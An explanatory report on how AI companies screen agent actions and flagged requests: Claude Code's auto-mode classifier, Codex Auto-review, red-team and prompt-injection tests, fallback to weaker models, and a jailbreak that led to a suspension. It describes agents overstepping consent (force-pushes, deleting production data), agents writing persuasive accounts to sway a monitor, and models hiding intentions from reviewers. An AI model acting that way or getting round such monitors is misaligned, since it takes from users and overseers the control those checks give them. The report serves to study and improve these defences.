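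Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much false alarms disrupt the user's work. Without the second stage, they would soon bring back the interruptions auto mode was meant to remove. In a session with 200 harmless calls that reach the classifier, stage one alone would wrongly block 17 on average, while both stages together would wrongly block 0.8. Auto mode returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Stage one alone would reach the 20-block limit after about 235 harmless calls, and both stages together would reach it after about 5,000.

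A wrong block also does less harm here than in a chatbot, where the user loses the answer. Claude receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. Anthropic says a false positive usually leads to one retry. This is presumably why a false-positive rate of 0.4% is tolerable, even though Anthropic's misuse filter refuses only 0.05% of traffic.

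The other way of combining two reviewers is to let an action run only if both allow it. Jing and colleagues tried this on their formal access rules by adding gpt-oss-safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B. The second reviewer corrected the first's one wrong approval but rejected another 171 valid requests.

The best-known figure about auto mode, its 17% miss rate, comes from nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 6.6% figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, since 6.6% of 52 is 3.4, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Anthropic also used these same actions to tune stage one, so 6.6% is probably too low. The set includes only overeager actions that somebody noticed. The false positive rate is much better supported, at 40 in 10,000 calls, though those calls came from Anthropic, which designed the system.

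### Hiding the agent's explanations

The classifier reads what the user wrote and what the agent did. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls from the classifier's input.

Claude Code removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input because an agent that is about to delete something may also have written a persuasive account of why the deletion is safe, such as that the user implicitly approved it earlier or that the target definitely belongs to the agent. The classifier might accept this account if it read it. Claude Code also removes the results of tool calls so that the classifier can't follow prompt injections, which are planted instructions meant to take over the agent. These may appear in the web pages and files by strangers that tool results include.

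Anthropic also tried showing the classifier everything, but it performed worse on the overeager actions, which Anthropic attributes partly to the longer transcript and partly to the agent's framing. Given only the tool calls, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

The classifier can often judge an action from the agent's commands alone. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can evaluate the script, because writing it was a tool call. If a web page leads the agent to send passwords to an unknown address, the classifier can detect this from the command, without seeing the page.

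The classifier can't check where the agent got its facts, because the transcript it receives includes the agent's lookups but not their results. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4812, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the user's jobs and found exactly one, or picked the closest name on a list of other people's jobs. Similarly, the agent may check whether a code repository is public before sending files to it, but Anthropic's configuration guide warns that the answer doesn't reach the classifier in requests sent by Claude Code itself. The user has to provide that information in a message or in the settings.

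Anthropic has since restored some of this information more safely. Before a command that might discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself now checks for such work and reports the result to the classifier. The classifier also receives the project's standing instructions. These facts don't pass through the agent, so it can't embellish them.

Two further checks cover gaps left by the hidden text. A separate probe scans tool results for prompt injections before the agent reads them, and adds a warning to any that look suspicious. The other check covers subagents, which Claude starts to handle parts of a task. Claude's instructions to a subagent appear where the classifier normally reads the user's words, so anything Claude asks for would look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the instructions before the subagent starts and reviews the subagent's work at the end.

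Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier also removes evidence. OpenAI's misalignment monitor for GPT-6 Astra reads the model's reasoning, so it could catch an agent that plans something harmful through steps that each look innocent. Anthropic's classifier couldn't catch that agent, but it may catch one that conceals its intentions and then takes a visibly harmful step. Anthropic considers the two methods complementary.

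### Danger seen, consent misread

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch. The force-push was a way of doing the cleanup, but the user had not agreed to lose the history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering later actions too.

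More reasoning doesn't necessarily help a model judge consent. A model that has to explain its decision will look for signs of consent, and in a long conversation it will usually find some. That may be why stage two cleared correctly flagged actions more often when they were overeager (11%) than when they were leaks (4%), where consent is less often in question. The 11% is only five or six actions, however. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt to fix the problem, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

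The current rules depend more on the user's wording. According to Anthropic, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, while asking it to "force-push this branch" does. Saying only "you can force-push" isn't enough because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action, and a few actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, stay blocked whatever the user says. A user can also set limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The classifier finds these limits by rereading the transcript, so a limit is lost if the system shortens a long transcript and removes the message that set it.

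Ji and colleagues tested this weakness in April 2026. They wrote 128 requests that were clear about the goal but vague about its extent, and placed things the user had authorised next to very similar things that belonged to somebody else. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised actions. Among actions that reached the classifier, it let through 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. The number of tasks Claude completed safely rose from 38 with no checks to 42 with auto mode.

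As Ji and colleagues stress, these results don't contradict the 17%. Their test consisted entirely of borderline cases, and more than half of the actions in it were unauthorised. It also used invented environments and ran each request once. Another Claude model judged the actions, and it agreed with a human on 44 of the 50 that the human checked. The test does show how much the miss rate depends on the kind of request. A company whose engineers share servers and give short instructions should expect a miss rate above 17%.

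Ji and colleagues also found that the classifier caught broad commands more often than precise ones. It missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range. They suspect that the classifier treats a wide scope as a sign of danger instead of checking whether each target belongs to the user. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the mix of tasks explains part of the trend and the two confidence intervals overlap, contrary to the paper's claim. But the explanation is plausible, since a classifier that can't read tool results often has no way to check who owns a target.

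### The comparison with human approval

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It has since become the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that the classifier is at least as safe as an average user who clicks through permission prompts. By then users were approving 97% of these prompts.

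The main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

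Requiring both the testers and auto mode to approve each command would have raised the total only from 937 to 943, because the testers refused just six commands that auto mode allowed. This suggests that a tired human is not a useful second check on the classifier, at least for commands of this kind.

The experiment probably exaggerates the gap for careful users, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and approving a dangerous command harmed nothing they cared about. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which favours a classifier that recognises danger well but has trouble judging consent. The experiment measured only how many dangerous commands each side stopped, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The classifier's earlier false positive rate of 0.4% suggests it didn't score well by refusing too much, unless the changes since March have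 raised that rate.

Even so, the gap of 75 percentage points could be greatly exaggerated and still be large. Many people have also stopped reviewing actions in real use. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off, and about half of active command-line users had written rules to approve some shell commands automatically. A classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions is a large improvement for someone who runs with no checks, though Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step back for someone who reads every command carefully.

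Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, harm per session would be the same in both modes. Users also chose their own mode and may have switched to manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it graded.

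At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic offers as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. This figure is even weaker evidence, because with a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked calls, all harmless, would have a 10% chance of a block.

### Deliberate attacks and Codex Auto-review

Anthropic paid more attention to overeager agents than to attackers when it tuned the classifier, so it asked outsiders to attack the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and withheld others. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository was public. In a second test, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

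Those two figures combine attacks that Anthropic had seen with attacks it hadn't. On the unseen attacks alone, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed and missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of these, the new one missed about 8%, which would mean that most of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic doesn't report whether the changes led to more false alarms. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no figures but lists open problems. One is when to intervene. A risky change to a program may do no harm until somebody runs or publishes it. Blocking it early stops legitimate work, but waiting leaves fewer chances to catch it.

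Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a prompt injection test. The company tried 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each, against every model. None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

This is a good result for Claude but weak evidence about the classifier, because the models resisted nearly every attack by themselves. With all permission checks off, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, which would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts across three models. The ten attempts at each scenario are also not independent tests, so zero successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% on new scenarios of the same kind. Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to a successful attack reported by the security researcher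 Johann Rehberger.

The same test included GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has a comparable feature called Auto-review. With Auto-review, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 19.03% when Codex ran with full access and no reviewer. This drop of about two thirds is better evidence that a reviewer helps than anything in the Claude results.

The test doesn't settle how the two products compare. Anthropic paid for it and published it, and according to a footnote, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before publication. Both agents used a browser through add-on tools supplied by Trajectory Labs, without the protections that each company builds into its own browser tools. Codex sends such tool calls for review only if they require approval, so some attacks may never have reached the reviewer. However, the attacks had been optimised against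 an older Claude model, which if anything should have made them more effective against Claude.

OpenAI's own account is more favourable. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a sandbox replaces the first stage. Codex can act freely inside the sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only the actions that need to go outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Of the seven it denied, Codex found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask the user about three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

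In April 2026, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting, so it did some reasoning about every action it reviewed. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user intended. The reviewer blocked 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections across three kinds of attack. The injection figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. OpenAI says most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 83% on real overeager actions, because each company wrote or collected its own cases.

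OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about what a reviewer should read. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look things up for itself. It could therefore check who owns job 4812, which Anthropic's classifier often can't do, but it also reads the text in which an attacker might have planted instructions. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. They add that a model hiding its intentions could write an innocent-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

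## Claude Fable 5 and the handing of flagged requests to a weaker model

When auto mode wrongly blocks an action, Claude usually tries another way, but a chatbot user whose harmless question sets off a misuse filter normally gets no answer. In June 2026 Anthropic tried to make such mistakes less disruptive with a method it calls fallback. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

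Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic considered the model too good at hacking and biological research to offer to everyone without restrictions, so it gave Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards off, only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. Everyone else got Fable 5. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which someone harvests a model's answers to train a competing model. The classifiers extend the company's earlier misuse filters. Opus, a weaker model, answers flagged requests, and the user sees a notice whenever it does.

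### The price of a false alarm

Fallback changes the sum an operator does when choosing a threshold. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, m the loss from letting the strong model answer a harmful request, and a the loss from refusing a harmless one. An operator who can only allow or refuse should refuse when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × a, that is, when

p > a / (a + m)

With a at 10 and m at 1,000, as in the earlier example of Chow's rule, the threshold is about 1%.

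With fallback, a harmless user loses only the difference between a very good answer and a slightly worse one. Call this loss b. A harmful user does get an answer, but from a model that can do less damage, so a smaller loss h remains. Fallback is better than allowing the request when

p > b / (b + m − h)

If b is 1 and h is 100, the threshold falls to about 0.11%, and the operator can flag requests that are one-ninth as suspicious. With these numbers, refusing is still best for requests with p above about 8%. Opus 4.8 can handle many of those because it has its own safeguards and may refuse them.

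The arrangement works only if the weaker model is weaker at the dangerous tasks. If h were 990, fallback would not be the best choice at any value of p. The weaker model must also be nearly as good at everything else, or b would be no smaller than a.

Tests by outside companies give a rough idea of how much the fallback improves results. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, on a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when every flagged question counted as a failure. These were exam questions, not attempts to build a weapon, so the 38-point gap consists of questions that were flagged by mistake and that Opus answered correctly.

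Opus 4.8 is a poorer substitute on longer tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of agents on long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled entirely by itself, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. A false alarm on such a task would cut the user's chance of success by about 30%.

A false alarm can also affect more than one answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may set off the classifier again, because the flagged message is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback.

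Developers who build on Fable 5 have to request fallback. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a flagged request sent through the developer interface is refused by default. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn developers to request fallback on every call, because features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and leave it out. If a developer overlooks this, a harmless request that is wrongly flagged will still be refused.

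Fallback also adds delay. If the classifier flags a request before Fable has written anything, the user waits through the failed attempt before seeing the first word. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how the automatic version for developers limits this delay. For about an hour, the system keeps a record of which model answered and sends later messages in the same conversation straight to that model. If the flag comes while Fable is already writing, the text on the screen stays there and Opus continues from it.

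### The safety margin and the four kinds of cyber request

When false alarms do less harm, a developer can accept more of them and set a wider safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set a much larger margin for Fable 5's cyber classifiers than in any earlier launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. The company knew that the classifiers would therefore flag many more harmless requests.

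The margin also acts as a buffer against jailbreaks. Suppose the threshold is 0.001, an ambiguous request scores 0.005 and a plainly harmful one scores 0.5. A trick that divides every score by ten gets the ambiguous request through, but the harmful one still scores 0.05 and the classifier flags it. If the threshold had been 0.1, the same trick would have let the harmful request through. Anthropic describes a jailbreak as minor if it lets through only requests inside the margin or some ambiguous ones beyond it. More serious jailbreaks unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours.

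In July Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should and shouldn't flag. In this list, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a penetration test is an attempt to break into a system with its owner's permission.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Flag everything |
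| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Flag, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but flag a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, though some false alarms will occur |

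Searching for flaws in software can fall into either dual-use category, depending on whether other models could find the same flaws. A classifier can't tell this from the request, because nobody knows which flaws a program contains until someone looks. At best, it can guess from how hard the program seems. The correct category can also change when another company releases a better model. A wide margin avoids some of these guesses by sending much of the doubtful work to Opus.

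Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of traffic that the company's weapons filter refuses, because a session can contain many requests. If each request had an independent 0.25% chance of being flagged, 4.9% of 20-request sessions would include at least one flagged request. Anthropic didn't report how many of the flagged sessions were harmless.

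An average over all users also hides how often fallback happened to people in the affected fields. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that fallback to Opus 4.8 occurred on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. The reported fallback rate for Agents' Last Exam was about 35%, but the published pass rates (22.8% without fallback, 17.6% with it and 22.0% overall) imply that Opus was used on only about 15% of the tasks.

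### Launch, suspension and return

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes an immediate backlash from AI researchers against the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic had expected some complaints. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, told reporters that it was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer harmless requests to be rerouted over time.

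The strictness was meant to keep attackers out, and the tests before launch were encouraging. An outside programme that paid people to break the cyber safeguards produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. In another test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests, even when testers added one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief initial testing.

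At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

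The letter cited national security but gave no details, so most of what the public knows about the government's concern comes from Anthropic, which received the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it understood the government to believe somebody had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to point out several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

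Anthropic replied that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also argued that all safeguards in the industry have similar narrow gaps, and that a general standard of recalling models over such gaps would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

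If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. Catching the request would also have achieved little, because the system would have passed it to Opus 4.8, which could do the same work unless its own safeguards intervened. But the tests are weaker evidence that the classifiers work as they should. Anthropic called the bypass minor, the kind that mostly reaches requests in the safety margin, yet it also lists writing exploits as high-risk dual use, which the classifiers are supposed to flag. The weaker models also matched Fable 5 only on the flaws in the Amazon report. Anthropic doesn't report whether the same technique would have worked on harder programs, where Fable 5 might find flaws that the others miss.

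On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a newly trained classifier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to one technique. Anthropic reports that the filter blocks that technique over 99% of the time. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

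The 99% figure was given without a sample size and applies only to the technique as reported, which an attacker would try to vary. The new classifier ended the suspension, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic has published no figure for this increase. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days users were complaining about tighter limits on coding and blocks on basic biology questions. By Anthropic's own account of the bypass, the classifier's main effect on security was to move a low-risk task, along with some ordinary debugging, from Fable to Opus.

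The dispute also led Anthropic to propose a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that offers no gain over existing tools scores 0 overall. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model find the Log4Shell vulnerability would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool or model could find it then. The same jailbreak would score 0 now because every scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon finding would score at or near 0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models holds, but a government that doubted the comparison would score it differently.

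### Fewer biology fallbacks

Fable 5's broadest restrictions were on biology. Anthropic's earlier filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but the company was no longer sure that was enough. The system card describes an exercise in which teams using Mythos 5 had to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams that included specialists. A model that makes up for missing expertise in crop protection might also help someone without the relevant expertise develop a weapon, so Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests going to Opus. It estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

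On August 7 Anthropic announced that it had narrowed the restriction by rewriting the classifier's constitution and retraining the classifier, with feedback from inside and outside experts. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 can now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and it can give doctors more support. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

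Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests and dual-use research, but it hasn't published how many harmful requests the old and new versions miss. These miss rates can't be worked out from the 85% reduction in flags. If 10,000 flagged biology requests included five harmful ones, the update would reduce the flags to about 1,500 whether the new classifier still caught all five or only two. Retraining on better examples can reduce both misses and false alarms, while raising the threshold alone can't. Anthropic may have reduced both, but outsiders can't check this without the miss rates.

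Cybersecurity followed with Fable 5.1, the next version of the model. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promises Claude Code users that the cyber safeguards will intervene about 60% less often per session. Some of this drop comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, though it still isn't allowed to write exploits. Looking for vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

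The announcement also calls the 60% a reduction in false positives, and it describes the earlier 85% as a reduction in flags on harmless, elementary questions. In August, the 85% referred to all biology-related fallbacks. The descriptions are nearly equivalent if almost every fallback that disappeared was a false alarm. That is likely, since harmful requests are rare, but it is an assumption.

### Who is asking

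Retraining cannot teach a classifier to tell a penetration tester from an attacker when both send the same words. Anthropic writes that the legitimate and harmful cases differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", but an attacker can claim authorisation as easily as a professional can. In biology, Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

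In the formula above, p depends on the sender as well as the text, and a verified-access programme supplies the missing information about the sender. If one in 200 people who ask for help breaking into a particular kind of server means harm, p is 0.5%, well above the 0.11% at which fallback becomes worthwhile. If only one in 20,000 of the staff at vetted security firms means harm, p for them is 0.005%, and the best choice is to let the strong model answer. The classifier can stay as it is, and Anthropic applies a different rule to its flags for these users.

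Anthropic runs two programmes of this kind. The Cyber Verification Program gives defenders access to certain Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cyber restrictions, and the company plans to add Mythos models. Anthropic developed the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. It lets approved organisations use Mythos 5.1 for professional biology while all its other safeguards stay on, so a vaccine researcher in the programme gets help with virology but not with exploits.

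Access is still narrow, and at launch only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. A student, an independent researcher or a small foreign company with an equally good reason to use it would still get Opus. Verification also covers people and organisations, not individual requests, so it offers little protection against a dishonest employee or a stolen account. In an earlier incident, contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted use of Mythos Preview.

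Anthropic also uses evidence from beyond the text of a single request. Its safeguards for Opus 5 use various signs of how trustworthy an account is. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it at first required all customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 because this rule would have let Anthropic keep the test's secret questions. Anthropic later began offering Fable 5 and 5.1 without data retention to eligible customers, as a temporary arrangement until a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud is ready.

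### A restriction that users couldn't see

Fable 5 had a fourth restriction, on work that could speed up the development of frontier AI, and at first Anthropic applied it without telling the user. The original system card disclosed that in a narrow set of cases Anthropic would modify requests and use steering, which alters a model's internal activations while it runs. The model would still answer politely, but it would be less useful for building advanced language models. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the system card put the affected share at about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

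After a fierce reaction, Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within 48 hours. The June 11 system card describes a visible fallback to Opus, like the one for biology and cybersecurity requests. In it, Anthropic says it worries about speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. The company's terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, but a classifier is needed for the people most willing to break those terms. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has legitimate reasons for the restriction, including competition, but that hiding it was a serious mistake.

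Secrecy helps against attackers, because a notice would show them which wording to avoid next time, but it makes false alarms far more harmful. An engineer who knows that Opus answered can rephrase the question or use another company's model, while one who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it for days. In that case b can exceed a in the formula, and an honest refusal would serve the harmless user better. Anthropic would also stop receiving the complaints about mistakes that it relies on to improve its classifiers, because nobody would know a mistake had occurred.

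### Who pays for a blocked request

At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that a classifier blocked before Fable produced any output. Since September 2026, it has charged for these requests if the block came from the biology, distillation or frontier AI development classifier. Requests that the cybersecurity classifier blocks before any output are still free.

Anthropic says it charges for these blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks. When blocked requests are free, someone with thousands of accounts can try one wording after another. The company charges in the categories where it measures the fewest false positives. It publishes no false-positive rates, but the choice suggests that false alarms are more common in cybersecurity, where charging for them would anger a larger number of legitimate customers. People can therefore still probe the cybersecurity classifier without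 being charged for blocked requests.

Anthropic charges extra for the fallback answer, at the weaker model's prices. Switching models in a long conversation is normally expensive, because the new model can't use the old one's cache and has to process everything again. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens, and Opus 4.8 costs $5. With 100,000 tokens of earlier conversation, storing the text afresh for Opus would cost about 63 cents. As Bricken and colleagues explain, Anthropic instead charges as if the text were already in the cache, which comes to 5 cents. Before September, a customer whose request was wrongly blocked paid less than one whose request went through. Under the September rule, a customer whose biology request is wrongly blocked also pays the 10 cents for reading the cached conversation on Fable 5.

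### Fallback on Opus 5 and 5.5

Anthropic has since extended fallback to cheaper models, including Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Both check every request, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that what happens to a flagged request depends on its subject.

| Subject of the flagged request | Sent to Fable 5 or 5.1 | Sent to Opus 5.5 | Sent to Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
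| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's |
| Frontier AI development | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No restriction of this kind |

The substitutes in the table depend on the models' abilities. Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects in biology, so it can serve as the safe substitute there. Anthropic considers Opus 5 strong enough in cybersecurity to need a substitute of its own. Opus 5.5 improved enough in biology to need classifiers similar to Fable 5's. In all these cases, the user can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or chooses another model.

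False alarms do less harm when the substitute model is better. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. On a test of scientific research by agents, Anthropic measured 29.0% for Opus 5 and 24.7% for Fable 5, a difference within the margin of error. Opus 5 completed any biology tasks that Fable 5's safeguards flagged, which makes the comparison slightly less clear, but a biologist whom the classifier wrongly sends to Opus 5 may hardly notice the change. However, if the substitute becomes equally good at the dangerous tasks, handing requests to it provides no protection.

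Handing flagged requests to a weaker model already fails for distillation, because someone collecting a model's reasoning to train a competitor can still learn from a slightly weaker model. At launch, Anthropic passed flagged distillation attempts on Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 and 5.5 now outright block attempts to extract their reasoning, and the developer interface recommends no substitute model for such requests.

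## Routers that decide which requests get a reasoning model

Most routers are meant to save money by sending easy requests to a fast, cheap model and hard ones to a reasoning model. Their classifiers estimate how difficult a request is, or sometimes how sensitive. Anthropic's fallback instead uses a classifier to detect harmful requests and keep them from its strongest model.

A router picks the model before any answer exists, so it can use only the conversation so far. An answer cascade lets the cheap model answer first, checks the answer, and calls the expensive model only if the answer fails the check. The check has more evidence than the router, but whenever an answer fails, the operator pays for two answers and the user waits for both.

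### When the costly model is worth its price

Let q₁ be the probability that the cheap model answers a request correctly and q₂ the same probability for the costly model. Let c₁ and c₂ be their costs, and v the value of a correct answer. The costly model is worth using when

v × (q₂ − q₁) > c₂ − c₁

that is, when its expected gain in quality exceeds its extra cost. An operator can count the user's extra waiting time as part of c₂. Only the difference between the models matters, so a question that both would get wrong should go to the cheap one, however hard it is.

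Suppose a company's fast model costs 1 cent per request and correctly answers 95% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones. Its reasoning model costs 10 cents per request and correctly answers 97% of the easy requests and 85% of the hard ones. If a correct answer is worth 50 cents, the reasoning model adds 1 cent of value on an easy request and 22.5 cents on a hard one. It costs 9 cents more in both cases, so the router should send only the hard requests to the reasoning model.

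Real routers make mistakes, so the third row of the table is for a hypothetical router that sends 70% of the hard requests and 15% of the easy ones to the reasoning model.

| Strategy | Correct answers | Cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model for everything | 840 | $10.00 | $410.00 |
| Reasoning model for everything | 946 | $100.00 | $373.00 |
| Imperfect router | 905 | $33.40 | $419.30 |
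| Perfect router | 930 | $28.00 | $437.00 |

The imperfect router's mistakes cost $17.70. Leaving 60 hard requests with the fast model cost $8.10, and sending 120 easy ones to the reasoning model cost $9.60. If the router sent 30% of the easy requests to the reasoning model instead of 15%, the company would do slightly better to drop the router and use only the fast model.

### FrugalGPT and RouteLLM

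*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) describes the best-known early answer cascade. DistilBERT, a small language network, was trained to read a question with a model's answer and predict whether the answer was correct. An optimiser then chose which three models to try, their order, and the minimum score for accepting each one's answer. To predict the price of gold from news headlines, the system tried the small model GPT-J first and accepted its answer if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise it tried J1-Large, with a threshold of 0.37, and used GPT-4 only if that answer also scored too low.

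FrugalGPT matched the best single model at 98.3% lower cost on a headlines task, 73.3% lower on a legal task and 59.2% lower on reading comprehension. It could also beat GPT-4, because GPT-4 was wrong and GPT-J was right on about 6% of the headlines.

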